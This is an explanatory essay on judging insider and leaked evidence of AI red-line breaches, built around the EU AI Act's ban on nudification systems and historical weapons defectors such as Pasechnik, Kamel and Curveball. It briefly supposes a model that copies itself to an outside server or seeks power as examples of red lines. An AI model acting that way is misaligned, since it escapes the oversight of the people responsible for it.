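# How Much Weight to Give AI-Company Whistleblowers and Leaked Documents When a Red Line Is Said to Have Been Crossed

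## Breach findings and the evidence insiders bring

Governments and AI companies have declared some uses and abilities of AI systems off limits, and an employee may be the first to report that someone has crossed one of these limits. Suppose an engineer tells a regulator that her employer has trained a prohibited image generator, one that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. She provides three screenshots. The first shows her team's status dashboard, which lists a training run with the project's code name as finished. The second shows a manager's chat message saying that the model goes to "the Lisbon client" on Monday. The third shows a page of a test report, according to which the model undressed the person in eight out of ten photographs. The company calls the screenshots misleading and declines to comment further.

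The regulator needs to know exactly what the rule forbids before it can decide how far to believe her and what it may do based on three images.

### Red lines and breach findings

A red line is a prohibition on a specific AI behaviour, capability or use that is meant never to be crossed. A guest essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, distinguishes prohibited uses, which the people who deploy a system must avoid, from prohibited behaviours, which the developer must rule out by design. For example, mass surveillance of public spaces is a use, while giving a stranger working instructions for a biological weapon, however they word the request, is a model behaviour.

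What an insider can contribute depends on whether the red line bans a capability or a use. As *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out, testers can check a capability before release, while authorities can enforce a ban on a use only after misconduct or harm. If an engineer alleges that a model has a forbidden capability, the regulator can therefore demand the model and test it. If she alleges a forbidden use, the regulator has to reconstruct what happened from whatever records and witnesses remain.

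The wording of the rule matters as much. The OECD essay argues that a workable red line needs two boundaries, one around conduct that is definitely acceptable and one around conduct that is definitely not, with a grey area between them that case studies gradually narrow. It suggests that "autonomous self-replication" could meet this standard and that "power-seeking" would be much harder to define. An employee who reports that a model copied itself to an outside server is describing an event with a time and probably a log entry, whereas one who reports that a model sought power is mostly giving her own judgement, and a colleague who watched the same run could honestly disagree.

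A breach finding is a formal conclusion by a state, court, regulator or international body that somebody violated a prohibition. Newspaper investigations and resignation letters are not breach findings, though either may start the process that leads to one.

### What binds whom in December 2026

The clearest binding red lines are in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. The reference site *EU AI Act prohibited practices* lists ten banned practices, eight of which have been unlawful since 2 February 2025, including public social scoring. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, added the other two bans. One covers realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Both began to apply on 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender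 violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce them, and individuals and organisations can complain or go directly to court. Fines run up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

The engineer's accusation that her employer trained the system does not by itself describe a breach of the amendment. The law prohibits placing such a system on the market, putting it into service, or using it, but not training it. According to the preamble, the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. A provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, breaks the rule in only two situations. The first is when the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden images. The second is when such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, obtainable without significant technical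 modification, and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them.

So the engineer could be right about every fact she reports and still not have described a breach. The dashboard alone is evidence of something this ban permits. The test report bears on whether the output was foreseeable and reproducible. Only the chat message is evidence of the prohibited act, and only if "goes to the client" means delivery of the working system. Lisbon matters too, because a delivery to a client on another continent would need some other link to the Union. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks up the statute, shows that the Act covers a provider based anywhere in the world once it places a system on the EU market.

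If she had alleged that her employer trained a model able to copy itself, she would probably have had to rely on a voluntary promise. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) records that, at the Seoul AI summit, 27 nations and the EU signed a ministerial statement and 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Several companies also publish their own safety frameworks. Experts who met in London in December 2025 proposed that regulators measure how well companies keep to these frameworks, naming Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which collects their views, also lists a proposal for tamper-proof records of developers' commitments, so that nobody can escape a commitment by rewriting it later. Without such records, an insider who accuses a company of breaking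 its own policy needs to supply the version in force at the time. A court might treat a broken public promise as deception of customers or investors, but it would be ruling only on the deception.

No body above the level of states and the EU appears to have the power to declare that a state or a company has crossed a general AI red line. This is an inference from what governments are still asking for and refusing, and a new agreement could overturn it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, called for a political agreement by the end of 2026. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still urging states to build a framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI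 killer robots* reports that UN talks on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years and no commitment to binding rules. In September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Older treaties still apply to their own subjects. For example, a state that used an AI system to make a chemical weapon would violate the Chemical Weapons Convention.

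An international red line can be poorly documented. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. If either side later accused the other of breaking it, they would first have to settle what the two presidents had agreed.

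Insiders matter all the more because outsiders have no reliable way to learn what the chips in a data centre are computing, while an engineer with a login may know exactly. States can watch one another's investments in chips and electricity from outside, but not the computations themselves. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that verifiers (the bodies or states that check whether others are obeying a prohibition) cannot yet check rules about those computations, but could after about five years of serious effort.

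### Four kinds of insider evidence

Insider evidence is testimony or documents from someone who works or worked inside the accused organisation. It includes very different kinds of evidence, and people who have just heard a dramatic account tend to give all of it as much weight as its strongest part. Suppose the engineer tells the regulator: "I watched the run finish. My team lead told me a client already has the model. Here are the screenshots. It's illegal, and by spring they'll be selling it all over Europe."

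The first sentence reports what she saw. To test it, the regulator asks whether she was in a position to see it, how long ago it happened and whether she understood what was on the screen. She can reliably say that a run with a certain name ended on a certain evening, but her account of what went into it may be unreliable if another team prepared the data.

Her sentence about the client reports what the team lead told her, so her honesty guarantees only that the conversation took place. He may have been guessing, repeating a salesman's boast, or describing a demonstration as though it were a delivery. Her sentence is best treated as a lead to follow up with him, and then with whoever told him.

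The screenshots have an important advantage over testimony because, if they are authentic, they show what people wrote before the dispute began, when they had no accusation to support or rebut. But people at work write for particular readers and reasons. A manager who tells his superiors that a model will be released on Monday may be trying to look punctual. A screenshot also lacks most of the information that would help verify the original, such as the server's record of who sent the message, when they sent it, and whether they edited it.

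Her last sentence contains an interpretation and a forecast. "It's illegal" is a legal conclusion from an engineer who, as the text of Article 5 shows, may misunderstand what the law prohibits. Her prediction about the spring cannot be evidence that a breach has already occurred, although it may be a good reason for a regulator to hurry. An insider's interpretation is still valuable, because she may know things no outsider would guess, such as that "client" is the team's joke name for an internal test group. The regulator should record interpretations separately from the facts they interpret, so that a mistaken interpretation does not discredit sound observations.

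### Four questions to ask of each item

After sorting the items, the regulator can ask four questions about each. Is the document authentic, meaning that it is what it is presented as? Is the source reliable, judging by their access, competence, motive and past accuracy? Is the information credible, meaning that this particular claim is likely to be true, whoever made it? Is it complete, or do missing facts make it misleading? An item can fail any one of these tests and pass the other three, so a good answer to one question doesn't settle the others.

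Authenticity can fail by itself. A colleague loses the manager's real message, retypes it from memory in the same chat software with a false date, and gives the result to the engineer, who passes it on in good faith. She is trustworthy, the model really is going to Lisbon on Monday, and no other message would change the picture. The document is a fake all the same. An investigator who exposes it has learned nothing about whether the delivery took place, although the company will certainly talk as if he had. (For testimony, the matching check is whether the witness is who she claims to be and really said what others attribute to her.)

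Suppose a bad source sends the regulator a delivery record. The company dismissed him for falsifying expenses, and he has twice told reporters things that turned out to be false. The company's own servers confirm that the record is genuine, it covers the whole transaction, and what it records did happen. Nobody should take this man's word for anything, but the regulator can rely on the record without it.

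Evidence can fail on credibility alone when honest people are wrong. The test report is genuine, the engineer is careful and had full access, and she hands over every page and all the related correspondence. But the software that scored the images had an undiscovered fault and counted pictures of people in swimwear as nudes. The figure of eight in ten is therefore false, though nobody knows it yet.

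Incompleteness is harder to detect because the evidence itself passes every check. The chat message is real, the engineer is reliable, and the model did go to the Lisbon client on Monday. But in a later message, in a channel she could not read, the manager explains that the client is a firm hired to attack the model's safeguards in a closed test, and that the company will not release the model to anyone until the firm reports. Whether such a test counts as putting a system into service is a question for lawyers, but it is different from a sale. When true evidence misleads because related facts or documents are missing, the problem is called partial context. Examining the screenshot more closely cannot fix it. Someone has to obtain the rest of the conversation, which usually only the company has.

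Intelligence services judge the source and the information separately, recording the first judgement as a letter and the second as a number. Provenance, the record of where a document came from and who has held it, mainly helps establish whether the document is authentic.

### Opening an inquiry and declaring a breach

An inquiry exists to get the missing evidence, so it would be circular to demand that evidence before opening one. A wrong breach finding can also do much more harm than a needless inquiry, which wastes a regulator's staff time and causes a company some expense and embarrassment. A regulator that wrongly declares a breach may fine an innocent company, and between states a wrong declaration can bring sanctions or worse, which are hard to undo.

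The threshold for opening an inquiry can be far below the threshold for declaring a breach. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of a breach, multiplied by the harm of failing to act on a real one, exceeds the probability of no breach multiplied by the harm of acting needlessly. If overlooking a breach would be nineteen times as harmful as a needless inquiry, the regulator should inquire once the probability passes 5%. If a false declaration would be nine times as harmful as holding back a true one, the regulator should not declare a breach until the probability passes 90%. These ratios are invented, and people will argue about them, but hardly anyone would choose ratios that made the two thresholds equal.

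The European Commission gave an example of the lower threshold on the day the new bans began to apply. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking what they were doing to stop "nudification" apps from spreading. It sent them under a different law, the Digital Services Act, and made no finding. Some of the experts consulted by The Future Society went further. They worried that, in the case of psychological manipulation, the industry's insistence on quantifiable evidence before anyone acts could leave systemic harms permanently unaddressed. That is a good argument for inquiring early but a much weaker one for declaring a breach early, since a regulator with the power to demand documents can get better evidence first. An inquiry can also do harm, because word of it can damage a company that did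 nothing wrong, and the regulator's questions may reveal to the employer which employee talked.

Where the engineer's screenshots fall between the two thresholds depends on how much they should change the regulator's mind. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the evidence if the breach happened, divided by its probability if it did not. In its odds form, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is then a single multiplication:

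odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose that before the engineer arrives, the regulator puts the probability of a breach at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. It estimates that screenshots like hers would turn up in 30% of cases where a company had supplied a banned system and in 5% of cases where it had not. The likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 5, or 6.

1/49 × 6 = 6/49, a probability of about 11%

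That is enough to open an inquiry but far from enough to declare a breach. In a real case, people will argue mostly about the 5%, because it has to cover every way such screenshots could exist without a breach: a forgery, a faulty test, a misunderstood project, a missing second message. The answer also depends on the exact accusation. The same three images might justify a ratio of 50 or more for the claim that the company *trained* the model, but the claim that it *supplied* the model to a customer depends almost entirely on one ambiguous line from a manager.

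The ratio of 6 applies to the three screenshots together, because all three came from one engineer's view of one project. If she has misunderstood the project, she has misunderstood it in all three. Giving each screenshot its own 6 and multiplying three times would produce 82%, which is far too high. Independent corroboration, meaning evidence that does not derive from the original source, would justify a further multiplication. A newspaper article based on an interview with the engineer adds nothing, however prominent the newspaper. An invoice from the client in Lisbon could add a great deal, because she has never seen it.

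## Defectors who proved right about Soviet biological weapons and Iraq

Like the engineer's screenshots, an accusation about a secret weapons programme is hard to judge because it comes from one person reporting something outsiders cannot see. In 1989 a Soviet laboratory director told the British government that his country was violating the treaty against biological weapons. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law told UN inspectors what Iraq had done with its own weapons. Both men were right on the main point, and investigators could later check much of what they said against buildings, papers and other witnesses.

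### What Western governments believed before 1989

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has never had a body to verify compliance. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) explains that the United States and the Soviet Union removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft. A laboratory therefore did not violate the convention merely by studying plague, just as the engineer's company did not break the EU's rule merely by training a model.

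At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially worked on medicines. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas later wrote a long history of the programme. According to CISSM, Leitenberg's research centre at the University of Maryland, they drew on interviews with Soviet scientists, Central Committee papers and declassified American and British documents, evidence of a kind that nobody in the West had in the 1970s.

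Western governments had some evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme but gave it little weight. In 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The CIA blamed weapons research and the Kremlin denied it. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, recalls a senior British official calling the threat of biological weapons "nebulous" that year. After the United States gave up its own programme in 1969, Western governments had closed intelligence desks and moved their specialists to other work. Davis blames a belief that only explosive power mattered. By the mid-1980s British and American analysts had collected a good deal of intelligence pointing to an offensive Soviet programme, but had not managed to interest the people at the top.

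In Bayesian terms, governments started with low prior odds that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, and for a poor reason. They had decided that such weapons weren't worth having and assumed that Moscow agreed. Their opinion of the weapons had little to do with what Soviet laboratories were doing.

### What Pasechnik reported

Vladimir Pasechnik directed the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad, one of Biopreparat's main research centres. In October 1989, while in France on business with a laboratory equipment manufacturer, he went to the British embassy in Paris instead of flying home.

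British and American officials debriefed him in England. Little about their method is public. He told them that the Soviet programme was about ten times as large as the West suspected. His institute, which had a staff of about 400, had worked on adapting cruise missiles to spray plague, and Soviet scientists had made the plague bacterium resistant to antibiotics.

He had run the Leningrad institute, so he knew its projects at first hand, but he must have known other institutes mostly through colleagues. His figure for the size of the whole programme was an insider's estimate. Still, he could name places and describe equipment and its purpose, which gave the British and Americans something to look for. The Spectator (1993) was the first to name him in the British press, more than three years after he defected.

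At first the two governments used his information in private. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which President Bush, Margaret Thatcher or their senior officials pressed the Soviet leadership to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, though Leitenberg cites Politburo papers as proof that he knew it did. No international body ever found that the Soviet Union had breached the convention. The convention allows states to complain to the Security Council, but Moscow had a veto there.

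Meanwhile, Soviet officials were removing the evidence. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes how, a few weeks after Pasechnik's defection, they met and decided to destroy everything connected with secret work at his institute and make it truly civilian. Preparations for foreign inspectors had started well before he left. By 1988 Biopreparat had a manual of answers for employees to memorise, in case inspectors asked what a room was for or why it contained a certain machine. A special unit drew up blueprints for an imaginary biodefence plant to explain why supposedly civilian buildings needed such extreme safety measures.

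### What the visitors saw in January 1991

Gorbachev eventually invited a joint British and American team to visit four Biopreparat institutes, at Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad. The team chose them because Pasechnik knew them well. Negotiations over the terms took so long that staff had time to clean up and rehearse.

The visits took place in January 1991. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to bar the team from the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing aerosols (clouds of fine particles that people can inhale). They also tried to keep the visitors away from a chamber built for explosive tests. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted that they were studying smallpox, but their superiors then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's institute, the hosts said that the test chambers were agricultural equipment and that the milling machines were for grinding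 salt.

The visitors found no weapon, but they had little time, could hardly examine any documents, and met resistance from their hosts when they tried to take samples. Each observation could in principle have an innocent explanation, since a legitimate vaccine laboratory also grows dangerous germs and has secrets to protect. But it is hard to explain why such a laboratory would have a chamber for using explosives to disperse material as an aerosol. Pasechnik had told the team which buildings mattered, the team found the kind of equipment he had led them to expect, and the people in charge gave implausible explanations for it. If he had invented his account, the visitors would probably have found ordinary laboratories.

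Evasion alone is weaker evidence than it seems. Any military dislikes foreign inspectors, and managers may lie to hide waste or a side business. The evidence at Koltsovo was stronger because technicians had admitted the smallpox work before their superiors denied it.

The Soviet side insisted on visiting American sites in return. In December 1991 a delegation went to four of them, including Fort Detrick in Maryland and Pine Bluff in Arkansas, and saw dilapidated bunkers and derelict filling lines from before 1969. The Soviet side officially concluded that the United States had a mothballed capability, but one member of the delegation concluded that it did not.

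### What Alibek added

That member was Kanatjan Alibekov, who now calls himself Ken Alibek. He had been first deputy chief of Biopreparat since 1988, and Pasechnik had been one of his directors. Alibekov resigned in January 1992 and moved to the United States that October, where officials questioned him at length.

By then Boris Yeltsin had publicly admitted, under American pressure earlier in 1992, that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that it had continued until March of that year. He also conceded that weapons work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and a deputy foreign minister, Gregory Berdennikov, called the programme "one of the best guarded secrets of the old Soviet Union", as The Spectator reported. The breach had therefore been established without Alibek, but he could say how large the programme had been, how its managers had hidden it, and what the visitors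 of 1991 had missed.

He described from headquarters the same large network that Pasechnik had known from one institute. He also confirmed that the Leningrad scientists had worked on cruise missiles, and he explained that the milling machines used a blast of air to turn bacteria into fine powder. He had more information about smallpox than the Koltsovo technicians. International rules restricted Soviet stocks of the virus to one institute in Moscow. Biopreparat had considered moving those strains to Siberia to have an excuse for the smallpox already there, but the Ministry of Health refused. He had prepared the institutes for inspection himself and accompanied the Western visitors, so he could tell them firsthand that their hosts had deceived them.

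Alibek's knowledge did not come from Pasechnik, and in that sense he was a true second source. But the two men had worked for the same organisation and could have heard the same office rumours. Alibek also arrived three years later, after watching which rooms the foreigners asked to see, so he would have known what to talk about if he had wanted to please them. His 1999 book is weaker confirmation than his first debriefings, because Pasechnik's story was public by the time he published it. The strongest parts of Alibek's account are those that Pasechnik could not have supplied and that Alibek had no need to guess, such as the instruction manual and the Ministry of Health's refusal.

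The accounts don't match perfectly, either. Pasechnik described plague work at his institute, and the visitors found plague studies there. Alibek and Handelman write that the authorities forbade highly dangerous germs inside the city, so the institute concentrated on processes and equipment. Both accounts could be true if the institute used weakened strains. Honest witnesses normally differ in small ways like this, and perfect agreement would be more worrying.

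Others added to the evidence. In August 1992, before Alibek reached America, Britain and the United States protested to Russia using information from another defector. Zilinskas notes that Russian scientists who stayed at home also began to discuss their secret work. These scientists had no American or British host to impress, and one of them, Igor Domaradskij, published a memoir in 1995.

### The trilateral process and its limits

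In September 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia signed a joint statement, later known as the Trilateral Agreement. In it, Russia said it had stopped offensive research and dismantled its production lines, and the three countries gave each other the right to visit their non-military biological sites.

It first led to a Russian commission of inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute, which met for four days that November. The British and American observers asked the questions while the Russian members looked on. The commission concluded that nobody at the institute was currently doing anything improper, and the observers left deeply frustrated.

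Visits in October 1993 and January 1994 were more useful. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, the teams found large production halls in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers and space for weapon-filling lines, all of which are hard to remove quickly. The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the places the teams saw, and made it reasonable to believe him about some they had not seen. They also confirmed that the Soviet Union had violated the convention after 1975.

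They could not show whether the violation had ended. Russia kept its military laboratories closed throughout, and its official account of the old programme, presented in October 1994, fell far short of what the other two governments expected. Russia also demanded visits in return, including to the American drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it agreed to a visit only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Anger in the American drug industry contributed to Washington's decision in 2001 to reject a proposed inspection system for the whole convention. The trilateral talks wound down in 1996. According to Leitenberg, three military laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014.

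So insiders and inspectors together provided strong evidence of a past breach but weak evidence of a continuing one. Pasechnik could report what he had seen up to October 1989, and Alibek up to early 1992. Even a government that fully trusted both men could not learn from them what was happening inside closed sites in 1996.

### Where specialists part company with Alibek

Alibek went on making claims for years, and some have held up badly. The best known is in the first chapter of *Biohazard*, where he describes a 1988 meeting at which a general announced a decision to arm SS-18s, intercontinental missiles with ten warheads each, with disease agents. He writes that he calculated that ten warheads would need at least 400 kilograms of anthrax, which his factories could produce in ten to fourteen days. Leitenberg reports that he found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had a biological warhead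 for an intercontinental missile. The delivery systems he did find, sprayers and small bombs for aircraft, could not have reached the continental United States, apart from Alaska.

The meeting may well have happened. Alibek was in the room and did the sum himself. But a plan to arm a missile is not an armed missile, and he writes that Biopreparat's staff paid little attention to the details of deployment and that he had never before met anyone from the unit responsible for it. For the meeting he is a direct witness, but for the existence of the warheads he is something closer to the engineer repeating what her team lead said about the client. (He also writes that Soviet scientists had fitted biological agents to older, single-warhead missiles by the 1970s, and here too Leitenberg found no evidence.)

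Davis also writes that missiles were ready to carry plague even before 1985, but he gives no source. He may have had separate intelligence, or he may have been repeating one of the defectors, in which case his account adds nothing to theirs. Leitenberg's failure to find evidence is some reason to doubt the claim, since he and Zilinskas interviewed participants and had Central Committee papers. It doesn't settle the question, because the military's own laboratories are still closed.

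Alibek also made claims further removed from his old job. In 2003 he and another professor suggested that smallpox vaccination might make people more resistant to HIV. Two leading medical journals rejected the work, and the smallpox expert Donald Henderson said the theory did not hold up at all. Alibek also had "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein possessed weapons of mass destruction, although his career had given him no direct knowledge of Iraq, and searchers later found no biological weapons there. By 2007 he also had a financial interest in biodefense. The Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* reported that his company would seek to sell drugs to the American government's emergency stockpile. He told the newspaper that a biological attack could kill "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of people.

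None of this makes Alibek's account of Biopreparat false. Most of it concerns things he managed, and other evidence supports much of it. A verifier should trust him most about his own office, less about the army's missiles, and hardly at all about Iraq, where he was offering an opinion like any other expert. A source's reliability varies by subject, so any single grade for him would have been wrong.

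### Kamel and the chicken farm

Unlike the Soviet Union, Iraq already had inspectors in the country. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN created a special commission, UNSCOM, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with the nuclear programme.

Iraq had admitted to some of its past weapons work by the summer of 1995. It had acknowledged a project to enrich uranium in centrifuges, for example, but not the Rashdiyah site where its engineers had developed them. It had conceded much less about biological weapons. According to *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks*, a transcript from 1998, UNSCOM reminded Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, that until 1995 his government had denied having any offensive biological programme and denied that its al-Hakam factory was part of one. The phrase "until 1995"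 does not show how much Iraq had already conceded earlier that year.

The inspectors had their own reasons for disbelief. *FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule* describes how UNSCOM learned that Iraq had ordered tonnes of growth medium, which is used to grow bacteria, from the British company Oxoid. Iraqi hospitals used only about 200 kilograms a year. This is good evidence of a hidden programme, and none of it came from a defector.

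On 8 August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the general who had headed Iraq's military industries, fled to Jordan. Reuters' *Jordan* (1995) recorded that Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, told reporters Kamel had been in charge of all the weapons programmes. Baghdad had to assume that Kamel would talk. On 20 August, according to the IAEA, Iraqi officials led an UNSCOM team to what soon became known as the chicken farm, which supposedly belonged to Kamel's family. Its buildings held more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes of documents about every category of forbidden weapon, along with tonnes of various metals.

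Accounts differ on how the boxes got there. *The Concealment Theory and Priority Issues* (Al-Saadi, 1998) gives the Iraqi government's version, that Kamel and a few others had kept the material without the government's knowledge. Kamel called the story a joke. He told the inspectors that managers had asked employees of the military industries to take documents home. An aide who had come with him said that missile moulds had been on his own farm until 1992.

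The government's story let it present years of official concealment as the private misconduct of a traitor. A false account of where the papers came from did not make their contents false, and inspectors could compare them with factories, purchases and people they already knew about. The danger was that the government, which had handed over a hundred boxes, could have kept others back. Three years later, in the talks with Aziz, UNSCOM was still asking for the 1991 directive on which weapons material to destroy and which to keep, and for reports on how officials had carried it out.

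### What Kamel said on 22 August

Two days after the visit to the farm, Ekeus questioned Kamel in Amman for about three hours. Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and Nikita Smidovich, a Russian who worked for UNSCOM, were with him. Alibek and Handelman describe a Soviet diplomat, apparently Smidovich, who told Biopreparat's representatives a few years earlier that he wasn't stupid and they could at least tell him the truth.

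UNSCOM's *Note for the File* is the surviving record. Smidovich wrote it from his notes. Kamel spoke Arabic and a member of the Jordanian royal court interpreted, so the English phrases that people later quoted come from Smidovich's notes of the interpreter's translation. The questioners also suggested some answers. When Kamel said there had been "very few" biological missile warheads, Ekeus suggested twenty-five and Kamel agreed. The number matches what Iraq later declared, but Kamel's agreement is weak independent evidence for it.

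Kamel confirmed that Iraq had made biological weapons, filled bombs with them before the Gulf War and produced VX, a nerve agent. When Smidovich asked whether Iraq had destroyed the weapons and agents, Kamel answered, "Nothing remained." He later said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself, and summed up, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed."

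He said that Iraq had kept blueprints on microfiche, and that its special guards were hiding two missile launchers and computer disks about the nuclear programme. He named two men who would know where they were. Asked why anyone would keep launchers without missiles, he called it "the first step to return to production". A fair summary of his testimony is that Iraq had lied about its weapons, no longer had them, and was keeping the means to make them again.

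Parts of Kamel's account are shaky. He first said that the destruction took place after inspectors arrived. When Smidovich objected that they had found no traces of it, Kamel said it happened before they arrived, and then that it happened the same month. He denied that Iraq had begun a crash programme in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel, although Iraq itself had told the inspectors about it and the IAEA reported it as fact. Near the end, Smidovich asked why Iraq had kept some of its missiles and chemical weapons, and Kamel said that those were real weapons and that Iraq worried about Iran. This probably refers to an earlier period, but someone who distrusted him could read it as an admission that Iraq still had them.

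Kamel told his visitors that he would now work against Saddam's government. Describing hidden stockpiles would have helped him do that, but he said there were none. A claim that damages the speaker's own cause deserves more weight than one that serves it. However, Kamel had run the programmes and hoped for good relations with Washington, so it also suited him to be the man who had ordered the destruction. Still, the Iraqi government, which agreed with its most important deserter on very little else, was giving the same assurance. Aziz told Ekeus that month that Iraq had destroyed all its prohibited weapons, according to Ekeus's interview with Middle East Quarterly.

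### How officials used half of his testimony

In the months before the American-led invasion of 2003, officials who argued for war cited Kamel's defection as proof that Iraq had hidden its weapons and that inspectors had needed a defector to find out. His revelations supported this, but the officials left out his statement that the weapons no longer existed. According to the BBC, the public did not know about that statement until 2003.

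The record became public through *Newsweek*, whose reporter John Barry had obtained it. Until then, people had known Kamel mainly for exposing Iraq's deceptions, as FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed* pointed out. A CIA spokesman called the *Newsweek* report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue", according to Democracy Now!, but the record reads as the magazine had described it. Kamel was no longer alive to be asked. He had returned to Iraq in early 1996 after assurances from Baghdad, and Saddam's secret services killed him, according to Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003).

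Not everyone who kept quiet meant to mislead the public. *Newsweek* reported that the inspectors had suppressed the statement to bluff Saddam into revealing more. This is a respectable tactic, since investigators need not tell a suspect everything a witness has said. But years later, the public had only half of the testimony and no way of knowing that the rest existed.

There were also decent reasons to doubt Kamel. Davis reported in 1999 that UNSCOM believed Iraq had preserved its biological capability from 1991 to 1995 and had no confidence that Iraq had abandoned the programme. Iraq had not handed over the papers that could have confirmed the destruction Kamel described. An official could have quoted Kamel in full and explained why he disbelieved the claim of destruction, so that listeners could judge the argument for themselves.

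A small calculation shows how much the missing part of Kamel's account could matter. Suppose somebody in 2003 thinks Iraq is as likely as not to have forbidden weapons, which is odds of 1 to 1. He hears that Kamel exposed a large programme and years of lying, and judges this three times as likely if Iraq is still armed as if it is not. That raises his probability that Iraq is armed to 75%. Then he hears that Kamel also said the weapons were gone, and judges this a quarter as likely if Iraq is still armed as if it is not. That lowers his probability to about 43%.

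after the first part: 1 × 3 = 3, a probability of 75%

after both parts: 3 × 1/4 = 3/4, a probability of about 43%

The numbers are invented, and a reader who thinks Kamel was lying about the destruction would put the second ratio close to 1. With these numbers, Kamel's full testimony lowers the probability that Iraq still had the weapons, but quoting only half of it raises that probability. Every sentence in the quoted half is authentic and accurate, so this is a case of partial context in testimony.

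### Why these defectors were worth believing

Pasechnik had run a laboratory, Alibek had helped run the organisation above it, and Kamel had commanded Iraq's weapons industry. They described what they had managed, often in details as specific as the purpose of a machine or the name of a man who knew where something was. Such details quickly expose a liar if someone can check them on the ground. In both countries this was at least partly possible, and it mattered more than any judgement of the defectors' characters.

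Insider evidence about biological weapons has also been false. According to Leitenberg, American agencies used a double agent after November 1969 to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its own biological weapons programme. The messages stopped in 1971. Soviet intelligence apparently never worked out where in the United States the programme was supposed to be, and Leitenberg doubts that the messages influenced Soviet decisions. The failure to find a single site should have cast doubt on the agent, though a state determined to believe in the programme could always conclude that the Americans had hidden it well.

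These cases are famous for having turned out right, so they can't support a general rule on their own. Suppose nine in ten defectors who proved right had direct access. If eight in ten of those who proved wrong had it too, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1, and a verifier learns almost nothing from access. If only three in ten had it, the ratio is 3. Studying Pasechnik and Kamel can't show which ratio is closer to the truth. Curveball, the Iraqi informant whose mobile germ laboratories did not exist, also supplied plenty of technical detail.

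A list of defectors who proved right also leaves out those who told the truth about places that nobody later entered. The Soviet Union collapsed, and Iraq had lost a war and had to admit inspectors, but few accused states are ever so open. If one of Russia's closed military laboratories was still making weapons in 1996 and somebody who worked there reported it, his report would still count as unconfirmed.

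## Curveball's inventions and the grading of sources

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany, told German intelligence officers in 2000 that his country was making biological weapons in trucks. German and American officials gave him the code name Curveball. Like Pasechnik, he described a hidden programme in technical detail and claimed inside knowledge of it, but he had made it up. The Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study* of 2005 gives the fullest account of how his claims spread. President Bush appointed the commission after American intelligence agencies turned out to be wrong about nearly all of Iraq's supposed weapons programmes.

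### What he claimed and who could question him

Curveball said that Iraq had moved its production of biological agents into mobile units in 1995 to escape UN inspectors. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the team that searched the country after the invasion, he described seven units and said three had begun production. He also named engineers and gave six locations. He claimed to have been on site in 1998 when an accident during a production run killed twelve workers.

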